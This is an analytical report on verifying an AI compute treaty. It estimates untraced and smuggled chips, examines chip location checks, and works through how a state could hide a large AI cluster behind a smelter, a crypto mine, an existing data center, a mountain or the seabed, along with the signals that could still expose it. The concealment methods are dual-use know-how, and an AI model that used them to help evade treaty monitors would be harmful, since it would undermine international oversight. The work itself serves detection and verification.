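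Most of this evidence is missing when a country makes its own transformers. China is the world's largest producer, so an order for a Chinese site need not involve a foreign company or go through customs, and its grid companies buy so many units that three more would attract no attention. Chinese factories also make generators and chillers. A heavy trailer still has to carry each transformer on a public road, but this only helps if someone notices it and has a reason to care. Transformer records are therefore most useful against a state that has to import its transformers from a country willing to share information.

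### Counting chips from the factory

The supply of leading AI chips is much more concentrated. An AI chip combines logic silicon, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory silicon that feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins the two. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging, while three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory. They conclude that inspectors could monitor production, and could halt it if monitoring failed. They leave out the Chinese memory maker CXMT, which Epoch AI reports is increasing its output of high-bandwidth memory.

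Chip accounting compares the number of chips produced with the number that known owners hold. If both figures are right, the difference is the most that could be hidden. Epoch AI estimates sales mainly from chip sellers' revenue, then divides them among owners. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending to estimate each one's share. By the end of 2025, five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

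In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, which left 4.5 million untraced. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of these to China without naming the companies. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call all these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because the totals match Epoch's figures in that unit.

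They expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The million is a judgment, since nobody has done that work yet, and it would be enough for ten reference sites. In April 2026, Epoch AI also found an error of about the same size in its own count. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

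Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, but not where they are. If a state took 100,000 H100-equivalents from a company that owned a million and moved them to a secret site, the count would not change. The count excludes unsold inventory, but chips count as sold once they reach their immediate buyer, often a company that assembles servers, so some chips in the total may not be installed yet.

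The untraced remainder is likely to grow even if the accounting doesn't get worse. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the 20.2 million in the earlier count. A 5% error in that year's output would be 1.15 million. Chip accounting can rule out undeclared holdings on the scale of Google's, because 5 million H100-equivalents would exceed the untraced remainder. But a count with errors of several percent can't rule out the reference site, which is only 0.5% of the 20.2 million.

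### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling that followed shows how many chips can reach a country without appearing in the sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is enough for about seven reference sites, with the interval running from three to 16.

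Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted or that have gone missing. Epoch reduces this number to account for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up for undetected cases. Most of the uncertainty comes from its guess that between 10% and 80% of cases are detected. The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

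Two earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch's seller calculation follows the think tank's method.

The largest prosecution concerns the server maker Supermicro. The indictment accuses several employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that could neither store nor use that many. Brokers working with the defendants allegedly sent most of them on to China. Epoch estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment specifically says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and Epoch assumes in its model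 that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Half would be about 70,000 H100-equivalents, more than two thirds of the reference site's total.

These were still allegations when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026. A guilty plea in a case against a company called Hao Global gives a firmer but much smaller figure of 1,776 H100s, which are believed to have reached China. That many chips would fill 222 eight-chip servers weighing about 29 tonnes in total, little more than one truckload.

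Counting chips at their destination can reveal a gap that sales records miss. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown that they went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China.

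Customs records can give a similar warning. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Part of the gap could come from the two countries assigning the same goods to different origins or categories. The comparison also relies on import data that China publishes, and a state with a secret site could stop publishing its own.

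Trade data contains less information about any one shipment. C4ADS found only 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China, and it says this almost certainly understates the true volume. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier. That category covers far more than AI servers, and Malaysia was also building its own data centers.

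The United States has asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that Washington didn't want the servers to "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune (2025). In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport opened a shipment declared as computer parts and found 72 servers with AI chips worth about $13 million (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). The reference site would need about 170 shipments of that size.

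Most smuggled chips probably don't end up in the same place. One seller in China told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. So 660,000 is a poor estimate of the largest hidden cluster. But a state could collect smuggled chips from many buyers, or buy through a company like the one in the Supermicro case.

### China's own chips

Chips that China makes itself do not appear in the records of Nvidia or foreign customs offices. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, but the reference site would need only about 11% of one year's Ascend production.

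Outsiders can still estimate that production from the chips' components. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch calculated the 2026 figure from the number of chips each source of memory could support, and it expects the foreign stockpile to run out during the year. After that, Huawei will depend more on domestic suppliers, mainly SMIC for logic and CXMT for memory, whose output foreigners cannot audit.

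About half of the 1.5 million chips probably use a slower and more common type of memory, so inspectors could not count them by counting high-bandwidth memory, the main limit on Huawei's production. Huawei designed these chips for the first stage of answering a user's query, which needs less memory bandwidth. They would be worse for training, though a cluster could still use them.

Koopmanschap and Barten think China cannot currently hide a factory for leading chips, because it would have to be so large and complex. Nearly all of China's chips therefore probably come from plants that outsiders already know about, even if outsiders don't know exactly how many chips those plants ship.

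### Checking where chips are

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. A registry is useful only if someone can check it, and Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do so. Inspectors can visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, and a treaty could start with it, but states would have to let the inspectors in.

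A single inspection may not be enough to rule out smuggling. One $120 million order, placed through a Chinese broker, was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation in person. Epoch still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

The other way is for each chip to prove its location remotely. The chip contains a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 1,000 km away:

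maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Several servers in different places can narrow down a chip's location. Network congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal arrive faster, so a chip in Inner Mongolia could not normally appear to be in Texas. It could if someone extracted its key and put it in a device in Texas that answered instead. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the key as the main security problem, and think chips probably need better protection against tampering before the method would be reliable.

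A chip's answer gives only its rough location. This makes the method easier for owners to accept, since it need not reveal a data center's address, but the method would not expose an undeclared site in the same region as a declared one. If a chip never answered, inspectors would know it was missing but would still have to look for it. Scher and Thiergart's case for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings is therefore strongest for chips not yet made, because inspectors could follow those from the factory.

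No treaty requires either method. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on exported advanced chips. That August, a few days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, Nvidia argued against building kill switches or back doors into chips because hackers could exploit them. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed location software, but installation is optional, so an owner with something to hide would not install it.

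A legal requirement would apply mainly to new chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor beside existing chips to do the same job, but inspectors would first have to find those chips. The reference site could run entirely on H100s that Nvidia sold before any such requirement existed.

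## Hiding compute behind a smelter, a cryptocurrency mine or another large load

The owner of an undeclared AI data center has to explain why the site draws 200 MW around the clock. An aluminum smelter or a large cryptocurrency mine would provide an explanation, and it already has a high-voltage line and a substation. The utility also expects it to draw nearly constant power all year. If servers took part of that power and the plant cut its other use by the same amount, the meter reading would not change.

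Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could evade energy monitoring by disguising a data center as another high-energy facility, such as a power plant. Teague and colleagues compare an ordinary industrial building with an underwater site and find the building a much easier disguise, because deliveries and staff attract no attention there and little construction is visible. They add that such a site may be easier to detect once it is finished.

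In a podcast released in October 2024, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, that outsiders probably would not notice if China built the largest AI data center in the world. He believed that the world's largest aluminum plant was in China and drew more than 5 gigawatts. He doubted that anyone could tell if it switched from making metal to running AI, because China could easily open ten other smelters to replace the lost output. The host concluded that Chinese AI would then have to be controlled through chips.

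Dylan Patel's remark was offhand, and 5 gigawatts looks high for one plant. At 14 MWh a tonne, a smelter that size would produce about 3.1 million tonnes of aluminum a year, roughly 7% of China's production. He may have been thinking of several neighboring plants. The idea works just as well with a smaller smelter, and the loss is easy to calculate.

### What a smelter would give up

A smelter makes aluminum by passing a very large direct current through molten salt containing dissolved alumina, a white powder refined from bauxite. The current splits the alumina, and liquid aluminum collects at the bottom of the cell, called a pot. Hundreds of pots wired in series form a potline.

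Each tonne of metal takes about 14 MWh. A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year therefore draws, on average:

500,000 × 14 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 800 MW

To run the reference site at full load without changing the meter reading, the smelter would have to give up 200 MW of smelting, a quarter of its output:

200 MW × 8,760 hours ÷ 14 MWh ≈ 125,000 tonnes a year

At $2,500 to $3,000 a tonne, that metal would sell for $310–375 million a year. The reference site costs about $5.5 billion, so the lost sales would not deter a state that wanted the site badly enough.

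Making less metal also means the smelter needs fewer deliveries. Alumina is 53% aluminum by weight, so each tonne of metal takes about 1.9 tonnes of alumina. The smelter would need about 236,000 tonnes less alumina a year, or 26 fewer 25-tonne truckloads a day. It would also use at least 42,000 tonnes less a year of the carbon blocks that carry current into the pots and gradually burn away.

An auditor who knew the smelter's electricity use and true output could calculate how much electricity it used per tonne. Smelters commonly use 13 to 15 MWh a tonne. This one would appear to use 7 TWh to make 375,000 tonnes, or 18.7 MWh a tonne, which would be hard to explain for a working smelter. This figure depends heavily on the type of chip, because newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity.

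| Chips providing 100,000 H100-equivalents | Facility power (MW) | Metal given up (tonnes a year) | Apparent electricity use (MWh per tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend mix, as at Horinger | 252–294 | 158,000–184,000 | 20–22 |
| Nvidia H100 (reference site) | 200 | 125,000 | 18.7 |
| Mix at Stargate Abilene | 97–113 | 61,000–71,000 | 16 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 49–57 | 31,000–36,000 | 15 |

With Rubin chips, the smelter would look like an old, slightly wasteful one. The table assumes the cluster runs at full load all year. At the 60–80% load that Epoch AI considers typical, the gaps would shrink in proportion. So this check is good at finding a large cluster of older chips but poor at finding the same computing capacity on the newest ones.

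The check also works better in countries that make little aluminum. S&P Global reports that the United States had 25 active smelters in 2000 and has four now. According to Golden Aluminum, an American producer, those four made around 670,000 tonnes in 2024, which implies an average load of about 270 MW each. The reference site would displace 125,000 tonnes a year, or three quarters of an average American smelter's output and nearly a fifth of the country's. China makes more than 40 million tonnes a year, so the same loss would be about 0.3% of its output. Other smelters could make up the difference, as Dylan Patel suggested, but they would need another 200 MW to do it, so the extra demand would move to their sites.

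### Potline heat and server heat

A smelter sheds its heat without the cooling equipment that a data center needs. About 6 of the 14 MWh used to make a tonne of aluminum stay in the metal as chemical energy, and about 8 escape as heat. The molten salt is at about 960°C, so heat passes through the walls of the pots and warms the air in the hall, which rises out through vents along the roof. The cooling water for a data center's servers is only 30 to 60°C, and the operator needs fans, chillers or towers to remove the heat.

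Replacing 200 MW of smelting with 200 MW of computing would therefore raise the site's heat output from about 455 to 540 MW, even though its metered electricity use stayed the same. The smelting would have released about 115 MW of heat, while the servers release all 200 MW. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the heat of the chips is difficult to mask. It would be much less useful beside a smelter, at least from coarse public satellites, because the site was already hot and an increase of about a fifth could be mistaken for a change in weather or production.

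The cooling equipment would be more revealing. A potline hall doesn't have chillers. A smelter has some cooling for its casting shop and electrical gear, but nothing close to the 90 to 120 chillers, or five to seven large towers, that the reference site needs. Even the Rubin version would need about 25 to 35 chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten look for a large cooling array beside a small building, but that mismatch would be missing because a smelter is enormous. An analyst would have to compare earlier and later images and ask why a plant that had reported no expansion had added cooling.

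The idle part of the smelter would also be visible. A pot that is shut down cools and its contents freeze solid, and restarting it is slow and expensive, so operators avoid shutting pots down. A thermal image sharp enough to separate one end of a hall from the other would show a quarter of the roof cold. That would be hard to reconcile with an unchanged electricity bill, regardless of who keeps the records.

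### Cryptocurrency mines

A bitcoin mine is a closer match for an AI data center because it is also a group of buildings full of computers that draw constant power and turn all of it into heat. Dylan Patel recalled an estimate that the region around China's Three Gorges Dam once held about 10 gigawatts of mining, and he took this as evidence that China could power a giant AI cluster there.

Inside, a cryptocurrency mine has little in common with an AI data center. Mining machines guess numbers independently and need only a slow internet connection, while AI chips have to exchange results constantly over a fast network, which takes thousands of cables and switches. Mining machines can't train a model, so an owner who wanted to do that would have to replace all of them.

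Cryptocurrency mines also differ from AI data centers in their buildings. The Uptime Institute reports that many mines don't use standard server racks, and most have no spare power or cooling equipment and no batteries, generators or fuel for a grid outage. Some keep their machines outdoors under little more than a rain cover. Miners regard the hardware as disposable. An AI site needs racks that draw 130 kW or more, liquid piped directly to the chips and far larger power distribution equipment, according to Uptime Institute's *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* (2025).

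Some of these differences are visible from above. A typical mine lacks the backup generators that Epoch AI looks for. If rows of generators and new cooling units appeared at a mine that had run for years without them, that would be good evidence of a conversion. An owner could skip the generators and accept outages, and then only the cooling would change.

Cooling equipment is weaker evidence of hidden compute at a cryptocurrency mine than at a smelter, because at least one large mine already has chillers. SatVu's thermal image of the Rockdale mine shows heat at rooftop chillers (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*).

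Power use over time may be a better clue. Electricity accounts for almost all of a mine's operating costs, so many miners shut down for a few hours when power prices jump. AI chips are too expensive to leave idle. The reference site's servers and networks cost $3.8 billion, or about $2 million a day over five years, while a full day of electricity costs $240,000 at $50 per MWh. If the utility shared hourly records, they could show that a mine had stopped shutting down during price peaks, which would be worth investigating.

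A bitcoin mine's output is hard to check. Recent mining machines use about 20 joules per trillion guesses, so a 200 MW mine makes around 10 million trillion guesses a second, on the order of 1% of the worldwide total. Anyone can estimate that total from how quickly new blocks appear, but the estimate varies by several percent from day to day and doesn't show where the machines are. If a 200 MW mine stopped mining, nobody could tell from the bitcoin network which one it was. A mine also uses no raw material, like a smelter's alumina, whose absence would show that it had stopped.

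Hiding a data center behind a cryptocurrency mine also requires a country where a large mine would not attract attention. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and several governments search for illegal mines, so a mine there would need hiding too. Even in the United States, the 137 mines that Koopmanschap and Barten cite average only 75 MW, so relatively few could divert 200 MW to AI computing.

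### Sites that have already been converted

Companies are openly converting industrial sites to AI, because the grid connection is now the most valuable thing many of them own. A lawyer who arranges power for AI sites, quoted in The Information, says the quickest way to get it is to find someone who had a connection but never finished their project. Microsoft did this in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where its Fairwater data center uses a substation that the utility built for a giant display factory Foxconn later abandoned. Others have taken over power supplies developed for cryptocurrency miners, and the Uptime Institute dates the miners' own move into hosting to around 2020.

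The clearest smelter case is Century Aluminum's plant at Hawesville, in Hancock County, Kentucky. According to Golden Aluminum's account, which does not name the plant, it operated from 1969 until 2022, when Century idled it because of energy costs. It never restarted. *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) reports that the plant was sold to a data center developer. AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role* attributes the choice of site to its high-capacity power supply. According to Mysteel, a metals news service, Alcoa plans to turn ten sites that are idle or running below capacity into data centers, and expected to close the first deal by the end of June.

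The Hawesville smelter had been idle for more than three years before its sale. It still had a power line and a substation, but no longer had a reason to draw hundreds of megawatts. A secret cluster in a closed smelter would therefore appear on the utility's meter as a new load. The smelter would have to stay open to hide the cluster, and none of these projects is a documented case of a cluster running beside a working potline under one meter.

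xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis shows how fast a conversion can go. Cardoso Llach, in *The Mississippi Colossus*, reproduces a county aerial photograph from 2018, when the building belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. It stands in an industrial zone that also contains a large plant of the steel company Nucor. Within about three months of the project's announcement in June 2024, the site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

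Teague and colleagues' point about ordinary shipments and minimal construction applies to xAI's building, which hardly changed. It seems too strong for the substations, turbines and cooling equipment outside, which the Federation of American Scientists identified in a satellite image. But xAI had no reason to hide any of this, and a state might spend more time and money concealing it.

### Other industrial covers

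Other plants offer the same kind of cover to different degrees. The load sizes in the table are rough figures for large plants.

| Cover | Size of load | Load shape | How the heat leaves | Output that can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | 250 to over 1,000 MW | Flat | Hot air through roof vents | Metal, alumina deliveries |
| Bitcoin mine | Up to 500 MW | Flat, with pauses when power is expensive | Fans, sometimes chillers | Almost none |
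| Steelworks with electric furnaces | 50–300 MW | Large irregular swings | Hot exhaust, hot steel, some cooling towers | Steel, scrap deliveries |
| Chip factory | 100 to several hundred MW | Flat | Chillers and cooling towers | Wafers, though owners keep the numbers secret |
| Chemical plant | Tens of MW to over 100 MW | Mostly flat | Cooling towers, steam | Tonnes of product, raw materials |
| Ordinary cloud data center | 10 to several hundred MW | Nearly flat | The same equipment as an AI site | Nothing that can be weighed |

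A steelworks would be poor cover for a data center's steady load. An electric furnace draws heavily while it melts scrap and little between batches, so replacing it with a steady 200 MW load would change the power record even if the monthly total stayed the same. A steelworks might better hide the power swings of AI training, since a utility used to a furnace would be less likely to notice 25 MW pulses.

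Chip factories have the right cooling equipment, because their clean rooms need constant air conditioning. But the world has few large ones, and three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would send inspectors into them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already sends inspectors to plants that make certain toxic chemicals. Wasil and colleagues describe how these teams tour and inspect a plant, then go through its records. The inspectors are not looking for servers, but they would probably notice a hall full of them.

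A power plant, the example Wasil and colleagues give, could supply the servers without running their electricity through a customer's meter, but it would have to burn fuel for power it did not deliver. If a plant turned 40% of its fuel energy into 1,000 MW of electricity and kept 200 MW for a cluster, it would appear to be only 32% efficient. Its cooling system already removes about 1,500 MW of heat, so another 200 MW would be harder to detect than at a smelter. Fuel records would be a better test than images, but a closed state keeps those records itself.

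A conventional data center is the cover that most resembles an AI data center, because it has the substation, generators and cooling, and makes no product that inspectors could count. Scher and Thiergart note that power readings for a whole site stop being useful if other power-hungry work shares the building. With Rubin chips, the reference site's computing capacity would fill 157 racks, which take up at least 100 square meters without aisles and would fit in one room of a large data center. That room would still need 41 MW of IT power and the pipes to cool it, so an inspector would do better to trace cables and cooling water than to measure floor space.

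Baker and colleagues propose checking declared data centers the way inspectors check nuclear plants. Nuclear inspectors verify a facility's design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. For data centers finished before a treaty began, inspectors would have to rely on plans and measurements, which the owner might have prepared with the inspection in mind.

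### Where the evidence goes

Dylan Patel is probably right that an outsider could not detect a switch from smelting to AI computing from electricity data alone. The host's conclusion that control must then rest on chips goes further than Patel's remark supports, because neither of them discussed cooling. When a cluster draws its power through a smelter's meter, a searcher can still look for evidence in the smelter's metal output, the heat the site gives off and the deliveries it receives. How much a searcher can learn from each depends on who controls it.

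Output figures are the weakest evidence in a closed state. The government hiding the cluster also supplies the smelter's production figures, alumina receipts and electricity bill, and could adjust them to match. Foreign customers and suppliers keep their own records, but a smelter that buys its alumina and sells its metal at home has neither. Deliveries of chips and cooling equipment are better evidence if they cross a border, since an aluminum company would have little reason to order server-room cooling. Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal hidden sites, because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips.

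Heat is the only evidence that a foreign satellite can observe without help, and observing it depends on seeing the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that images and power records are independent, because a site that looks like a normal building may still draw an abnormal load, and a site that looks abnormal may draw a normal one. But a smelter makes both the building and the load look normal, so a searcher who combined the two tests as if they were independent would be more confident than the evidence justified.

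*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* (AML stands for anti-money-laundering), a forum post, suggests linking building permits, electrical and cooling upgrades, power and water use, job advertisements and satellite images, so that one oddity could draw attention to others. An aluminum company advertising for data center staff would stand out, for example. But many of the listed sources are American public databases, which would be of no use in the countries where a state-run disguise is most plausible.

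Hiding a cluster behind a smelter also leaves a searcher with far fewer sites to check. There may be 100,000 candidates among industrial buildings in general, but 80 to 90 plants the size of the example smelter could produce all of China's aluminum. Sharp commercial images of 10 square kilometers around each plant would cost well under $1 million, compared with at least $144 million for the whole country. An analyst could check every plant for new cooling equipment twice a year. This would miss a cluster whose owner had roofed over the equipment or cooled the cluster with river water, and it would not work for clusters hidden at conventional data centers, where cooling equipment is expected.

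If anything on that list looked wrong, an inspection could show whether the site was hiding a data center. Wasil and colleagues point to the chemical weapons inspectorate, whose members can call for an inspection at short notice when they suspect a violation. The reference site's 12,500 servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes, so an operator could not remove them from a smelter overnight. The 157 Rubin racks would fit on about a dozen trucks, so inspectors who gave several days' warning might find only pipes, cables and chillers.

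## Underground and underwater data centers

A cluster that draws its power through a smelter's meter still needs chillers or cooling towers outdoors, where a satellite can photograph them. An owner who wants to hide those as well could put the whole site inside a mountain or on the seabed.

Burial hides the halls, the chips and most of the equipment that Epoch AI counts to estimate a site's power, but it doesn't reduce the electricity the site needs or the heat it releases. Trucks still have to bring in the servers and, unless the owner uses an existing cavern, haul away the excavated rock.

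Housing the reference site underground would mean removing about 1.1 million tonnes of rock if the caverns were 10 meters high. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square meters for a 10 MW AI facility implies about 40,000 square meters for the reference site, or 400,000 cubic meters of solid rock. Moving it would take about 43,000 loads of 25 tonnes. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space, so a heap 10 meters deep would cover six hectares, or 600 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image.

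### Why the rock cannot absorb the heat

In a year at full load, the reference site releases:

200 MW × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ joules

Warming a cubic meter of typical rock by 1°C takes about 2.25 million joules. If the rock could warm by 20°C before the cooling water became too hot to use, one year's heat would need this much of it:

6.3 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2.25 million × 20) ≈ 140 million cubic meters

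That is a cube about 520 meters on each side, and the next year's heat would need another one.

Even this assumes that the heat spreads perfectly, but it travels only about 6 meters through solid rock in a year. If a flat tunnel wall takes in heat at a steady rate, the most it can absorb per square meter is:

q = kΔT√π ÷ (2√(κt))

Here k is the rock's conductivity (about 2.5 watts per meter per degree), ΔT is the permitted warming of 20°C, κ is the rate at which heat spreads through the rock (about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ square meters a second) and t is one year. Each square meter of wall can absorb about 7.5 watts, so 200 MW would need 27 square kilometers of wall, or hundreds of kilometers of tunnel 10 meters wide and 10 meters high. The heat therefore has to leave the mountain in air or water.

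Cooling an underground data center with air requires large openings. The 16,600 cubic meters of air a second needed to remove 200 MW of heat would fill about 1,700 square meters of tunnel at 10 meters a second, or some two dozen road tunnels. The site would need as many again to bring in fresh air. Water cooling is far easier to conceal because the flow needed to remove the same heat fits in a pipe less than two meters wide. A searcher looking for a large underground site should therefore start with mountains beside a river, a lake or the sea.

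Dividing the cluster makes air cooling practical again. If it were split across 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, each site would need about 80 square meters of exhaust tunnel. With Rubin chips, each would need less than 25 square meters, which would look normal at a working mine.

### A data center in a Norwegian mine

The best-documented underground site with AI chips is Lefdal Mine Datacenter, which opened in 2017 in a former olivine mine on Norway's west coast. BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), a reprinted trade article, places it 700 meters inside a mountain and 60 meters below sea level. Little is visible outside, and Lefdal says no neighbor has ever complained. In Memphis, by contrast, residents were the first to notice the gas turbines.

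The site had 37 MW in operation in 2026 and another 43 MW under construction, according to its new majority investor, 3i Infrastructure. BeBeez had reported 80 MW as already "utilized", probably by adding the two figures. One of the site's customers, the Norwegian national supercomputer Olivia, has only 304 Nvidia chips and uses 219 kilowatts.

Lefdal could still grow to the size of the reference site. BeBeez reports in a later article that the mine has 75 halls, most of them empty, with up to 120,000 square meters of floor, and could eventually reach 200 MW. An owner using such a mine would have little new rock to remove. Lefdal typically takes about 12 months from signing a contract to putting a customer's computers into service, and most of that work happens out of sight.

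Its heat goes into a fjord 500 meters deep. One level has 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each that transfer the heat from a freshwater circuit to the fjord water, so there are no cooling towers or rows of chillers to count.

The transformers are also inside the mountain. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* quotes the company as saying this protects them from intruders and drones. An analyst looking for a substation outside would miss them, but the site still connects to the regional 132-kilovolt network. A high-voltage line that ends at a mountainside with no town or factory nearby would justify a closer look. The owner of a secret site could, however, bury the last stretch of cable or claim that the line served a mine.

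### Looking for tunnels

Tunnels are easiest to find while workers are digging them. Satellite images can show the entrances, the new roads and the growing heap of excavated rock. The Federation of American Scientists' *China’s Expanding Missile Training Area* used such images to identify at least 16 missile silos under construction near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, along with tunnels that may be meant to conceal missile launchers. Western governments also used satellite images, together with other evidence, to expose Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, before it began operating.

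Images of an entrance don't show what a tunnel is for or how far it goes. Radar satellites can add some information by comparing signals from two passes to detect whether the ground has sunk by as little as a few millimeters. This works best above shallow tunnels in soft ground, because a deep cavern in hard rock may hardly move the surface.

Other instruments have to be much closer. Seismometers can record blasting and drilling, but from far away a secret excavation would be hard to distinguish from a quarry. A cavern slightly weakens gravity above it because the rock is missing. At a depth of 100 meters, the reference site's cavern would reduce gravity at the surface by about 0.4 milligals, less than a millionth of its normal strength. A portable gravimeter can measure that, but someone would have to carry it across the ground above the site. At 700 meters, the reduction would be about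 0.015 milligals, which is near the limit of a portable instrument and easily masked by natural variations in the rock.

### The military complex near Beijing

The most prominent suggestion of a hidden underground AI site concerns a military complex southwest of Beijing. In early 2025, the Financial Times published satellite images of the construction site and reported that it covered 6 square kilometers, with more than 100 cranes and deep excavations (Global Construction Review, *China building ‘doomsday fortress’ 10 times bigger than Pentagon*). Military experts suspected that the excavations were for bunkers to shelter China's leaders in a nuclear war. Renny Babiarz, a former US government satellite imagery analyst, told the newspaper that the site might have several underground facilities linked by passages, but that more information was needed (quoted in Taiwan News).

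Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also house an enormous AI data center. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Webster notes that the military purpose would explain the tight security and the digging. The site is far larger than the roughly 92 acres (0.37 square kilometers) he gives for a campus Meta is planning in Louisiana. Nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat.

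Webster also acknowledges that his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of a large AI computing site there. He adds that a government running a covert program would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but it means that a lack of evidence can hardly count against his idea, so the idea needs separate support.

The size of the complex adds little evidence, because a 200 MW data center would need less than 1% of the area. Webster's point about the lake is the easiest to check, and it probably weakens his case. Releasing 200 MW into a lake of one square kilometer would add 200 watts per square meter, about as much as average sunlight, and warm the water by several degrees. In a Beijing winter, open water on that lake while nearby lakes were frozen would be visible even in ordinary satellite images.

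Webster also assumes that a secret program would want one huge campus, since distance between sites slows training. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, and they think a state would accept 30% higher costs to avoid detection. Google's network between its sites was unusually fast, so the extra cost for a covert program might be more than 30%. Even so, a state able to build 20 small sites would have less reason to put all its computing in the most closely watched construction site in China.

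### Underwater data centers so far

An underwater data center is a sealed container of servers on the seabed, with a cable to shore for power and data. Teague and colleagues, whose 2026 study examines such sites as a way around an AI treaty, describe two designs. In one, the servers sit in a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen at normal pressure, and fans and seawater pipes remove the heat. In the other, the servers sit in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. The liquid is at the same pressure as the surrounding sea and transfers heat to the seawater through the container's walls.

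Existing projects are tiny beside the reference site, and much of what is known about them comes from their owners.

| Project | Owner | Status | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natick, phase 2, Orkney | Microsoft | Ran from 2018 to 2020 | 0.24 |
| Hainan | Highlander | Two commercial modules by 2025 | Not clear |
| Shanghai (only partly submerged) | Highlander | Running since May 2026 | 2.3, with 24 planned |
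| Jules Verne, Washington State | Subsea Cloud | Announced, no independent confirmation | About 1 |
| San Francisco Bay | NetworkOcean | Test capsule planned, lacked permits | 0.5 |

An underwater data center drawing 200 MW would need more than 800 capsules like Natick's. Teague and colleagues assume larger units of 2 MW, a size nobody has independently confirmed at a fully submerged site, and calculate that 75 to 100 of them would hold a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Spaced 15 to 30 meters apart, the units would occupy 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

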